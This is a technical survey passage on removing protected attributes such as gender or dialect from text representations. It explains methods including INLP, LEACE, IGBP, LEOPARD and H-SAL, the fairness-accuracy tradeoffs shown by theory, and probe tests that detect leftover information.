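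"Better" in the first statement means a lower loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The theorem covers every loss that is convex in the score, including the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. Convexity means that the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at the average score. Replacing every vector with the average of its group can therefore never increase a linear probe's loss. If the groups have the same average, this replacement gives every text the same vector and makes the probe's prediction constant, so no linear probe can have a lower loss than the best constant guess.

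Conversely, if the averages differ, a linear probe can do better than the best constant guess. Starting from that guess, adding a tiny weight in the direction from the men's average to the women's makes women score slightly higher than men on average, which lowers the loss.

This explains why one round of INLP failed in the example. It moved the group averages from (0, 2) and (0, −2) to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are closer together but not equal. INLP deletes the direction that best separates the groups, which is not always the direction in which their averages differ.

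### Mean projection, SAL and LEACE

A single projection can erase a concept with two values if the only requirement is that both groups have the same average. It does this by removing the difference between the averages. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) called this method mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. It removed gender information from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and words kept more of their original nearest neighbours than they did with INLP.

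Spectral attribute removal (SAL), developed by Shao, Ziser and Cohen, extends mean projection to concepts with more than two values. It computes the covariance matrix between the vectors and the labels, uses singular value decomposition to find the directions with the strongest covariance, and deletes them. For a concept with two values, SAL and mean projection are the same.

In the example, both methods set the second number to zero, because the group averages differ only in that number. This deletes more than necessary, because the second number was the first number plus or minus 2, and only the plus or minus 2 was related to gender.

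LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, avoids the extra loss. Among all linear maps that make the averages equal (including maps that also add a constant), it changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance between old and new vectors. Its formula is

g(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W whitens the data, which means that it transforms the vectors so that all directions have the same variance and no two are correlated. In these new coordinates, P keeps only the part that is correlated with the concept. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from x. For two groups the formula simplifies to

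g(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

where δ is the difference between the group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. LEACE and mean projection both move each vector along δ, but LEACE uses the correlations in Σ to decide how far. In the example it makes the second number equal to the first.

| | Original | INLP, one round | Mean projection, SAL | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
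| Woman A | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Woman B | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Man A | (−3, −5) | (−4, −4) | (−3, 0) | (−3, −3) |
| Man B | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Women's average minus men's | (0, 4) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average squared change | 0 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

LEACE's smaller change does less damage to a model's predictions. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting random directions had no effect. A drawback of LEACE is that, unlike SAL, it can make vectors longer. In early experiments, the values at some layers grew uncontrollably, and they had to blend LEACE with SAL's projection to prevent this.

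They also tested LEACE on the Bias in Bios dataset, using vectors from a BERT model that they did not train further. The accuracy of a linear probe for gender fell to chance after LEACE deleted a single dimension. RLACE, which searches for a good projection by gradient descent, came close but took about a hundred times as long. The accuracy of profession predictions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the RMS TPR gap fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 15.8 points. Users would normally train the last layer on the erased vectors, so the second result is more relevant, and in that case LEACE reduced the gap by only 4.0 points, compared with 11.4 before retraining.

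He and colleagues point out that LEACE guarantees exactly equal averages only in the data used to compute the map. In new texts, the averages are only approximately equal. A linear probe that does no better than chance on the original data does so by construction, and this result does not show how a probe would do on new texts.

### Nonlinear patterns

After LEACE, the two numbers in each example vector are equal, so a single number t describes each person. The women are at −1 and 1, and the men are at −3 and 3. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe trained in the usual way would give everyone a 50% probability of being a woman. But the men are farther from zero, so the rule "man if t is below −2 or above 2" classifies all four people correctly, and a small neural network can easily learn it.

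Even the simple cut-off "man if t is above 2" classifies three of the four correctly. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about loss rather than the number of correct answers. A linear probe that minimises cross-entropy gives t a weight of zero, so it would not find this cut-off.

The same thing happens with real vectors. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger trained neural-network probes to predict gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies. The probes were 99.4% accurate before LEACE and 98.6% accurate after it. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) found a similar result for word vectors. After INLP, a linear probe was 55.0% accurate and a nonlinear probe was 94.4% accurate. A profession classifier with hidden layers could also use this remaining information.

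### Iterative gradient-based projection

Iskander and colleagues replaced INLP's linear probe with a small neural network. For each vector the network computes a score f(x), where zero means that it considers both genders equally likely. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), then moves the vector towards the nearest point where the network is undecided:

x′ = x − f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

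The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. If the score is linear around x, the step lands exactly on the boundary between the two predictions. For a linear probe, the gradient is w everywhere, so the formula becomes INLP's.

A network with one hidden layer can compute f(t) = |t| − 2, which separates the women from the men in the example after LEACE. One step of IGBP moves the women from −1 and 1, and the men from −3 and 3, to the boundary at −2 and 2. The groups are now identical, so no probe can tell them apart. Real vectors usually have many such boundaries, so IGBP trains a new network after every step and repeats the process.

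IGBP takes larger steps for the vectors that reveal gender most clearly. Moving each vector to increase the network's cross-entropy loss instead would barely change these vectors, because the gradient of that loss is close to zero when the network is confident and correct.

On the biographies, again with BERT's original vectors, IGBP reduced the accuracy of a nonlinear gender probe from 99.3% to 69.7%. The TPR gap fell from 15.6 to 9.9 points, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%. With INLP, the probe's accuracy was still 95.8%, the gap was 13.5 points and profession accuracy was 75.7%. On the tweets, IGBP reduced the gap between the two dialects from 30.2 to 9.2 points, and accuracy fell by one point. Larger networks reduced the gap only slightly further. Predictions take longer with IGBP because every new text must pass through the whole sequence of networks.

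A probe accuracy of 69.7% is still well above chance, and IGBP is not guaranteed to work against other kinds of probes, because it removes only the information its own networks could detect.

### LEOPARD

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger) proposes LEOPARD, a method designed to make the entire distribution of vectors, not just the average, the same for each group. If it succeeded completely, no probe could recover the concept.

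This requires a measure of how much two distributions differ. LEOPARD uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of vectors within each group to the similarity of vectors from different groups:

MMD² = average k(woman, woman) + average k(man, man) − 2 · average k(woman, man)

k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / 2σ² )

The similarity k is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, and σ sets how quickly it falls. If women and men have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and MMD is zero. With this choice of k, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Suppose women in the example are equally likely to be at −1 or 1, and men at −3 or 3. With σ² = 2, the three averages are 0.68, 0.50 and 0.19, so MMD² is about 0.80. Both groups have a mean of zero, but MMD is positive because their spreads differ.

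LEOPARD searches for a projection that makes MMD small. The user first chooses r, the number of dimensions to keep. The projection is P = UUᵀ, where U is a matrix with r columns, and gradient descent adjusts U to minimise

loss = MMD² + γ · ‖UᵀU − I‖²

The second term, weighted by γ, pushes the columns of U to be perpendicular and of length one, as an orthogonal projection requires. After training, LEOPARD replaces P with the nearest exact projection. A smaller r erases more of the concept but also more of the other information.

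Saillenfest and Lemberger found that LEOPARD had trouble removing strong linear signals, so they added a "cascaded" version, which first applies a form of LEACE and then trains LEOPARD on the remaining dimensions. The table gives their results on the biographies. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that transform the vectors with a neural network instead of a projection. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

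| Method | Dimensions kept | Nonlinear gender probe | Profession accuracy | RMS TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% | 15.6 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% | 10.4 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% | 10.6 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% | 8.2 |
| FaRM | 759 | 58.8% | 55.6% | 7.3 |
| KRaM | 593 | 56.4% | 51.4% | 6.5 |

With 250 dimensions, LEOPARD hid gender about as well as FaRM and kept profession accuracy 14.5 points higher, but FaRM's TPR gap was smaller. Cutting LEOPARD's dimensions from 350 to 250 clearly reduced gender leakage but not the TPR gap. Even with 50 dimensions, when gender was almost impossible to predict and the classifier had lost a third of its accuracy, about half of the original gap remained.

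Saillenfest and Lemberger did not compare LEOPARD with IGBP. For IGBP, Iskander and colleagues reported a gap of 9.9 points and a leakage of 69.7%, close to LEOPARD's results with 350 dimensions, but IGBP's profession accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 72.7% for LEOPARD. The two teams started from nearly the same baseline, though they used different probes and different splits of the data. This suggests that LEOPARD is not clearly better at reducing bias. Its advantage may be that it deletes dimensions permanently, whereas IGBP keeps all 768, and a different probe might find gender in them again.

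LEOPARD did less well on the tweets, whose vectors have 300 dimensions. Keeping only 15 dimensions reduced the accuracy of a race probe from 88.0% to 57.2% and the TPR gap from 15.0 to 5.1 points, but sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM both reduced the probe's accuracy to 53.7% while keeping sentiment accuracy at 73.9%, although their TPR gaps were slightly larger, at 7.1 and 6.6 points. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute the loss of sentiment accuracy to LEOPARD's use of projections, which can delete dimensions but cannot rearrange the vectors within those that remain. In the invented example, no projection can make −1 and 1 coincide with −3 and 3 without deleting the last dimension, whereas IGBP moved the points.

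### Labels and access

INLP, mean projection, SAL, LEACE, IGBP and LEOPARD all need the vectors and concept labels for a sample of texts, but not the language model's weights. None of them work with a commercial model that returns only text, and editing the activations inside a language model requires access to its intermediate layers.

None of these methods needs task labels, such as professions, to compute the erasure, so the same erased vectors can be used for several tasks. Task labels still help in deciding when to stop INLP or IGBP and how many dimensions LEOPARD should keep. Some variants of LEACE do use task labels to compute the erasure. SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label, while He and colleagues make the group averages equal within each task label, which requires texts labeled for both the concept and the task.

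Once the function g is ready, it works on new texts without concept labels. Belrose and colleagues describe an exception, Oracle LEACE, which uses each new text's label to make an even smaller change. With two groups, it shifts each group so that its average matches the overall average. Because Oracle LEACE needs these labels, an employer who does not know applicants' gender could not use it.

Many organisations lack concept labels even for a sample, because they never collected them or because the law restricts their use. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with H-SAL, a version of SAL that uses people's descriptions of themselves instead of labels. The researchers tested it on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites where users can write a short profile. The classifier predicted from an answer's text whether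 other users had found it helpful.

H-SAL turns each user's profile into a vector h and computes the matrix of covariances between the answer vectors and the profile vectors:

Ω = (1/n) · Σᵢ xᵢ hᵢᵀ

It then deletes the k directions of the answer vectors that covary most strongly with the profiles. The reasoning is that if an answer and its author's profile both reveal the author's country, the country should contribute to the covariance between them. This can fail if the profile does not mention the attribute, or if the two texts covary for other reasons, such as the author's expertise. Probes could predict gender from the profile vectors with 62% to 75% accuracy, so the profiles contain some information about gender.

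The table shows gaps in true positive rate (TPR), in percentage points, on two of the four websites, averaged over classifiers built on BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For attributes with more than two groups, the gap is twice the standard deviation of the groups' TPRs. SAL used the actual attribute labels.

| Attribute | StackOverflow: no erasure | SAL | H-SAL | English: no erasure | SAL | H-SAL |
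|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| Gender | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Country | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Reputation on the site | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Level of activity | 7.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

H-SAL did about as well as SAL overall, even though it doesn't use the labels. Deleting the same number of random directions had much less effect, reducing the display-name gap on StackOverflow only from 4.9 to 4.2 points. H-SAL lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points across all websites and attributes, compared with at most 1.3 points for SAL.

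The cases where H-SAL beat SAL are less convincing. H-SAL deleted 50 directions, while SAL deleted only as many as the labels could identify. When Shao and colleagues let SAL delete 50 directions, its display-name gap on StackOverflow fell from 2.0 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 for H-SAL. The 95% intervals for the original comparison also overlap, at 1.4 to 3.5 points for SAL and 0.9 to 2.5 for H-SAL. When H-SAL deleted only five directions, it left a reputation gap of 2.1 points on StackOverflow, compared with 0.2 for SAL.

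The gender results are too weak to support a conclusion. Shao and colleagues inferred gender by matching display names to lists of baby names, which left only 532 test answers on the English website. Without erasure, the classifiers in the gender experiments were right only 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

An organisation without labels can run H-SAL and choose k by setting a limit on the accuracy it is willing to lose. But it cannot measure the TPR gap, so it would need labels for at least a test sample to find out whether the erasure worked.

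## What theory says about fairness and accuracy after erasure

If a representation is fully independent of gender, so that women's and men's vectors have exactly the same distribution, every classifier that reads only the representation satisfies demographic parity. The proof takes two lines:

P( h(x) = v | woman ) = P( h(x) = v | man ) for every vector v

⇒ P( c(h(x)) = y | woman ) = P( c(h(x)) = y | man ) for every class y

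The second line follows from the first because the classifier c turns each vector into a class without using gender. If the vectors that c labels "surgeon" are equally common among women and men, c labels equal shares of women and men "surgeon". Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, give this argument for any representation and any type of data. The argument covers linear classifiers and deep networks, even those built to discriminate.

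Even incomplete erasure limits the parity gap. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, show that a yes-or-no classifier's gap can't exceed the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of vectors, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of vectors. When there are equal numbers of women and men, the best possible probe's accuracy is 50% plus half this distance. So if that probe is 60% accurate, no yes-or-no classifier on the representation can have a parity gap above 20 points. Measured leakage is only a lower bound on what the best possible probe could find, so it sets no firm limit on the gap.

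### Equal opportunity requires more

Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that a guarded representation also guarantees equal opportunity if all four combinations of label and attribute are equally common. Their proof of demographic parity is sound, but the step from there to equal opportunity is not. Suppose a classifier labels these shares of tweets "happy":

| | Standard American English | African-American English |
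|---|---|---|
| Happy tweets | 80% | 60% |
| Sad tweets | 20% | 40% |
| All tweets, half of them happy | 50% | 50% |

Demographic parity holds. If the representation contains only this prediction, it is also independent of dialect, and no probe can beat chance on the balanced data. Yet the true positive rate (TPR) gap is 20 points. Such a gap could arise if the encoder captured sentiment less well in one dialect than in the other.

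The missing condition is independence within each class:

P( h(x) = v | woman, true class y ) = P( h(x) = v | man, true class y )

Parikh and colleagues show that this guarantees equal true positive rates (equal opportunity) and equal false positive rates, which together are called equalized odds. It also means that probes find no conditional leakage. In the table, a probe given only happy tweets could guess the dialect with 60% accuracy, so it would detect the problem that the probe on all tweets missed. On balanced data, independence within each class also implies independence overall, so a classifier satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity.

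### What linear guardedness guarantees

Linear guardedness, the aim of LEACE and similar methods, requires only that the groups have the same average vector. Any linear score w·h(x) + b then has the same average for women and men. But a classifier selects people who score above a threshold, and the share who do can differ between groups with the same average. After LEACE, the women in the four-person example were at −1 and 1, and the men at −3 and 3. A classifier that selects everyone above 2 selects half of the men and none of the women.

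Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove that a stricter condition does protect yes-or-no decisions. If there are equal numbers of women and men, and no linear probe has an accuracy more than ε above 50%, then the parity gap of any linear classifier with two classes is at most 2ε. This is because such a classifier can also serve as a probe. If it selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women, then guessing "man" for everyone it selects and "woman" for everyone else is right 60% of the time. So a gap of 20 points is impossible unless some linear probe reaches 60% accuracy. The result doesn't depend on how women and men are distributed across professions. It does not apply to the LEACE example, where a simple cut-off guesses gender with 75% accuracy.

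With more than two classes, linear guardedness can fail completely. Suppose the women's vectors are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the representation is linearly guarded. Now take a classifier for four professions that computes these scores from a vector (a, b):

| Profession | Score | Who gets the highest score here |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | a + b | The woman at (1, 1) |
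| Nurse | −a + b | The man at (−1, 1) |
| Teacher | −a − b | The woman at (−1, −1) |
| Lawyer | a − b | The man at (1, −1) |

Although each score is linear, choosing the highest of the four is a nonlinear step that divides the plane into four quadrants, one for each profession. Everyone the classifier labels a surgeon or a teacher is a woman, and everyone else is a man, so its predictions reveal gender exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this to any data where lines divide the space into regions that each contain only one gender.

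They then tested how much this matters for the biographies in Bias in Bios, after erasing gender from BERT's vectors with RLACE. For 15 random pairs of professions, classifiers that chose between the two revealed far less about gender than the original vectors did. For more than two classes, they searched for the labelling that would reveal gender most clearly, and found that four to eight labels were enough to recover gender almost perfectly. This is a worst case, and a classifier trained to predict 28 real professions may reveal much less. But the experiment rules out the argument, which Ravfogel and colleagues attribute to earlier work including *Null It Out*, that a linear last layer cannot use information that linear probes cannot find.

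### When the groups differ in their true labels

Full independence has a cost even when erasure is perfect. Imagine 1,000 male applicants, of whom 300 are qualified, and 1,000 female applicants, of whom 100 are qualified. The share of qualified people in a group is its base rate, here 30% and 10%. A classifier that satisfies demographic parity selects 200 people from each group and does so as accurately as possible:

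| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified but rejected | 100 | 0 |
| Unqualified but selected | 0 | 100 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 700 | 800 |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| True positive rate | 67% | 100% |

A perfect classifier would have no TPR gap. Demographic parity creates a gap of 33 points in favour of women, because the classifier must reject 100 qualified men and accept 100 unqualified women.

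The two error rates add up to 20%, the difference between the base rates. Zhao and Gordon prove that no classifier with demographic parity can do better:

error rate (men) + error rate (women) ≥ | base rate (men) − base rate (women) |

If a classifier selects a share s of a group whose base rate is p, its error rate in that group is at least |s − p|, because even the most accurate selection misclassifies that share of the group. Demographic parity requires s to be the same for both groups. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the two error rates therefore add up to at least |s − 0.3| + |s − 0.1|, which is never below 0.2.

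Changing s shifts the errors from one group to the other. Selecting 300 people from each group would make the classifier perfect for men but misclassify 20% of the women. Selecting 100 from each would make it perfect for women but misclassify 20% of the men. When one group is small, overall accuracy can be high even if all the errors are in that group. If women were 5% of the applicants and the classifier selected 30% of each group, its overall error rate could be as low as 1%, with all the errors among women.

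For classifiers that only come close to parity, Zhao and Gordon subtract the remaining parity gap from the right-hand side of the bound. The bound is often far below the errors that real classifiers already make. They tested it on the Adult dataset of US census records, where the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. Without debiasing, a neural network had a parity gap of 18.9 points, and its error rates for the two groups added up to 27.5%. Adversarial training, the same general approach as CausaLM's, reduced the parity gap to 3.2 points. The summed error rates rose only to 29.5%, and the overall error rate rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. Giving the adversary ten times more weight reduced the gap by another 0.4 points but raised the overall error rate to 20.1%. An imperfect classifier can therefore come close to parity with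 little loss of accuracy, although erasing the last traces of the concept may reduce accuracy much more.

### Choosing between the two kinds of independence

One might hope to find a representation that is independent of gender both overall and within each class. When the base rates differ, it would be useless. In any group, the share of people selected is p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Subtracting the men's share from the women's gives

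parity gap = p_w · (TPR gap) + (1 − p_w) · (FPR gap) + (p_w − p_m) · (TPR_m − FPR_m)

with w for women and m for men. In the hiring example the three terms are +3.3, +10 and −13.3 points, which add up to zero. The difference in base rates contributes −13.3 points, so parity is possible only if the error rates differ enough to cancel it. If all three gaps were zero, TPR_m would have to equal FPR_m, and the classifier would select qualified and unqualified men equally often.

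Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove the same for entire representations. When base rates differ, a representation that is independent of the group both overall and within each class contains no information about the label. They also work out what a compromise costs. For a yes-or-no decision in either group,

| TPR − FPR | ≤ ( parity gap + largest error-rate gap ) / difference in base rates

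where the largest error-rate gap is the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps, and all gaps are absolute values. Take a difference of 20 points in the base rates, as in the hiring example, and allow both gaps on the right to be 5 points. The true positive rate can then exceed the false positive rate by at most 50 points. If the base rates differed by 60 points, the limit would be 17 points, which is barely better than guessing.

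Smola and Smola trained three kinds of fair representation on census and criminal-justice data. They found that most results were well below this limit, so the methods had lost more predictive information than the theory requires.

Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of independence on tabular data. They report that most well-known methods did not remove the group information accurately, so they used normalizing flows, which are networks that map each group's data onto a shared distribution. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

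| Dataset | Independence enforced | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | None | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch | Overall | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch | Within each class | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Adult | None | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult | Overall | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult | Within each class | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Communities and Crime | None | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
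| Communities and Crime | Overall | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Communities and Crime | Within each class | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Overall independence nearly eliminated the parity gap in each dataset, but it increased the equalized-odds gap and greatly reduced accuracy. In the Dutch data, it made a model that was close to equalized odds very unequal. Independence within each class reduced accuracy only slightly and worked well on two datasets, but not on Communities and Crime. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits from erasure because their methods left much of the group information in place.

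INLP, SAL, LEACE and LEOPARD all aim for overall independence or a linear version of it, but most studies of the biographies judge the result by TPR gaps. Theory gives no reason to expect those gaps to vanish when women and men hold a profession at different rates. They may still shrink if the original classifier relied too heavily on gender.

Independence within each class requires task labels, and it can also hide real differences between members of the same class. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more severe in one group. An encoder that makes the sick patients in both groups look alike must give the same vector to patients with different degrees of severity.

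### One representation for every task or population

Erasure is appealing partly because an organisation could remove a concept from its vectors once and then let others use them for any purpose. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee fairness for all such uses.

Lechner and colleagues' result for demographic parity concerns changes in the population. Any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer must accept at least one person in one group and reject at least one person in the other. In a population made up only of such people, it would accept everyone from the first group and nobody from the second. Real populations are rarely so extreme, but they vary. The researchers point out that loan applicants differ between banks, branches and dates, and that whoever designs the representation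 cannot know all these distributions in advance.

In the hiring example, a smaller change can undo parity. Suppose the number of qualified women rises from 100 to 300 out of 1,000, and the classifier still selects every qualified woman and one in nine of the others. It now selects about 378 women but still only 200 men. The parity gap rises from zero to almost 18 points, although the base rates are now equal. Parikh and colleagues prove that independence within each class survives this kind of change, provided the members of each class stay the same in other respects.

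Lechner and colleagues have a second result, about different tasks on the same population. Suppose a representation allows perfect predictions for two tasks, such as identifying good surgeons and identifying good managers, and every classifier built on it must satisfy equalized odds for both. Then the perfect surgeon classifier must satisfy equalized odds even when someone uses it to pick managers, and vice versa. They show that this is possible only if women and men have equal base rates in both tasks.

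The requirement is very strict because it covers classifiers that a malicious user might build. The theorem shows that the representation alone cannot guarantee fairness in every use, though it does not establish that the separate classifiers an ordinary employer would train for each task would be unfair.

Adding other data to an erased representation can also reverse the erasure. Lechner and colleagues prove that two sets of features can each be perfectly fair alone but completely unfair together. In the four-profession example, each of the two numbers is independent of gender, but their signs are equal for women and opposite for men, so together they identify everyone's gender. A company that combined erased text vectors with other data, such as answers from an application form, would need to check the combined data for leakage.

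### Whether erasure lowers accuracy

Complete erasure always removes some information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what can remain. If Z is the erased version of a representation X and contains nothing about the concept A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information that Z retains about X, and the right side is the information in X minus the information X contains about A. If a person's gender can always be determined from X, and women and men are equally common, at least one bit is lost. A yes-or-no label also contains at most one bit, so the loss can matter a great deal if gender helps to predict the label, even though one bit is little compared with the information a vector of 768 numbers can hold.

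Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, analyse when it matters. They divide an input into task features, which the condition of interest causes, and sensitive features, which the protected attribute causes. In a photograph used to diagnose skin disease, the lesion is a task feature and the colour of the surrounding skin is a sensitive feature. They call a dataset unbiased if the sensitive features don't help to predict the label once the task features are known. Three kinds of difference between groups can violate this:

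| Source of bias | What differs between the groups | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the same condition appears | Doctors diagnose one group later, so its disease looks more severe |
| Prevalence | How common the condition is | More men than women in the data have the disease |
| Annotation | How people label the condition | Hospitals apply different standards to the two groups |

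Jones and colleagues then define two desirable properties of erasure. Erasure is effective if ordinary training would have put information about the attribute into the representation and erasure keeps all of it out. It is harmless if the erased representation is as informative about the labels in the test data as the full input.

Erasure cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data come from the same distribution, because being effective requires biased training data and being harmless requires unbiased test data. If the training data were unbiased, a well-trained ordinary model would not use the sensitive features, so erasure would have nothing to remove. An erased representation can use only the task features, so it would lack useful information if the test data were biased.

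The first step assumes that ordinary training ignores features that don't help. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on too little data may pick them up anyway, and that erasure could then improve accuracy even if the distribution doesn't change. They doubt this is common with large models and datasets, but it could matter for a text classifier with few labelled examples.

The proof does not show that erasure will help when the distribution does change. Jones and colleagues tested this with 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, using five datasets and eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. For each combination, they treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions by altering half of the positive cases in one group. They blurred these images to create presentation bias, deleted them to create prevalence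 bias, or relabelled them as negative to create annotation bias. They then compared ordinary training with two adversarial methods, one aimed at overall independence and one at independence within each class.

When the training and test data were both unbiased, erasure left accuracy about the same or made it worse for both groups in all eleven combinations. When the training data were biased and the test data were not, the results depended on how easily a network could recognise the attribute in the images, which Jones and colleagues call subgroup separability. With high separability, erasure improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group under presentation bias, with little harm to the other group, but offered little benefit under the other two kinds of bias. With low separability, it made accuracy substantially worse for both groups, perhaps because the same features then reveal both the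 attribute and the disease.

These results come from images and may not carry over to text. Probes identify gender almost perfectly in biographies, so text may be a favourable case for separability. But the correlations that researchers plant in text datasets are usually of the prevalence kind, for which erasure gave little benefit with images. CausaLM's accuracy still rose on balanced test data after training with such a correlation, although its template sentences were an easy case.

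A constraint on the predictions themselves may deal better with prevalence and annotation bias. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers training data in which one group has too few positive examples, or some of its positive examples are labeled negative. Under certain conditions, including limits on label noise, the classifier that is most accurate on the biased data among those satisfying equal opportunity is also the most accurate classifier on the true data. Demographic parity does not have this property under such broad conditions. A method that aims for overall independence therefore enforces demographic parity, the less suitable criterion for correcting these biases.

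In the usual training set of tweets, 80% of those in African-American English are happy, compared with 20% of those in Standard American English. If the test tweets have the same proportions, the base rates differ by 60 points. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, the error rates for the two dialects must then add up to at least 60% for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, so it can be at most 70% accurate. If the test tweets are balanced, the base rates are equal and the bound falls to zero. The same erasure could lower accuracy on the unbalanced tweets but raise it on the balanced ones, where dialect is a misleading clue.

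An employer needs a classifier that is accurate on future applications. If gender still predicts who is qualified in those applications, erasing it will tend to reduce accuracy. If the correlation came from the way the employer collected or labelled old records, erasure may improve decisions but still look harmful in a test on those records, because a classifier that reproduces their bias will score better. Jones and colleagues note that the right test is hard to run. It requires biased training data and unbiased test data, and anyone with enough unbiased data could train on that instead.

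## Tests of whether the concept is gone, and what was removed with it

These theoretical results assume a known degree of independence between the representation and the concept. In practice, researchers have to estimate it with tests. Even when an erasure passes a test, the concept may remain in a form that the probe missed, or the erasure may also have removed other information.

### A new probe after adversarial training

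The best-known early example of a test missing a concept that was still present dates from 2018. Elazar and Goldberg trained a small recurrent network to classify tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's representation. They used gradient reversal, as CausaLM later did, to change the encoder so that the adversary would fail. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50%, which is chance on their balanced data, and stayed there.

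They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe on its representations. The probe had the same architecture as the adversary and learned from the same tweets, but it did clearly better than chance:

| Task | Protected attribute | Leakage without an adversary | Leakage after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
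| Does the tweet mention another user? | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Does the tweet mention another user? | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. The new probe reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

This is probably because the encoder is trained only against the adversary's current state, so it can encode race in a way the adversary cannot yet detect. Elazar and Goldberg also found that rare words contributed. Tweets on which at least nine of ten new probes agreed contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes were split, and the encoder has few training examples from which to learn to remove the racial signal in rare words. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the leakage of race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that an adversary's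 accuracy during training is not evidence of erasure, and that a separately trained probe should check the result, preferably on unseen data.

### Word vectors that still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that gender information remained in debiased word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. They examined two debiasing methods. One, from 2016, deletes the direction between "he" and "she" from the vectors of words that are not gendered by definition. The other, from 2018, trains new vectors that concentrate gender in a single number, which users can then drop. Both greatly reduce how far words lie along the he–she direction, which was the standard measure of bias at the time.

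Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most towards "she". A clustering algorithm sorted the 1,000 debiased vectors into two groups without using labels. The groups matched the words' original gender leaning 92.5% of the time for the first method and 85.6% for the second, compared with 99.9% and 100% without debiasing. A nonlinear probe trained on 1,000 words predicted the leaning of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

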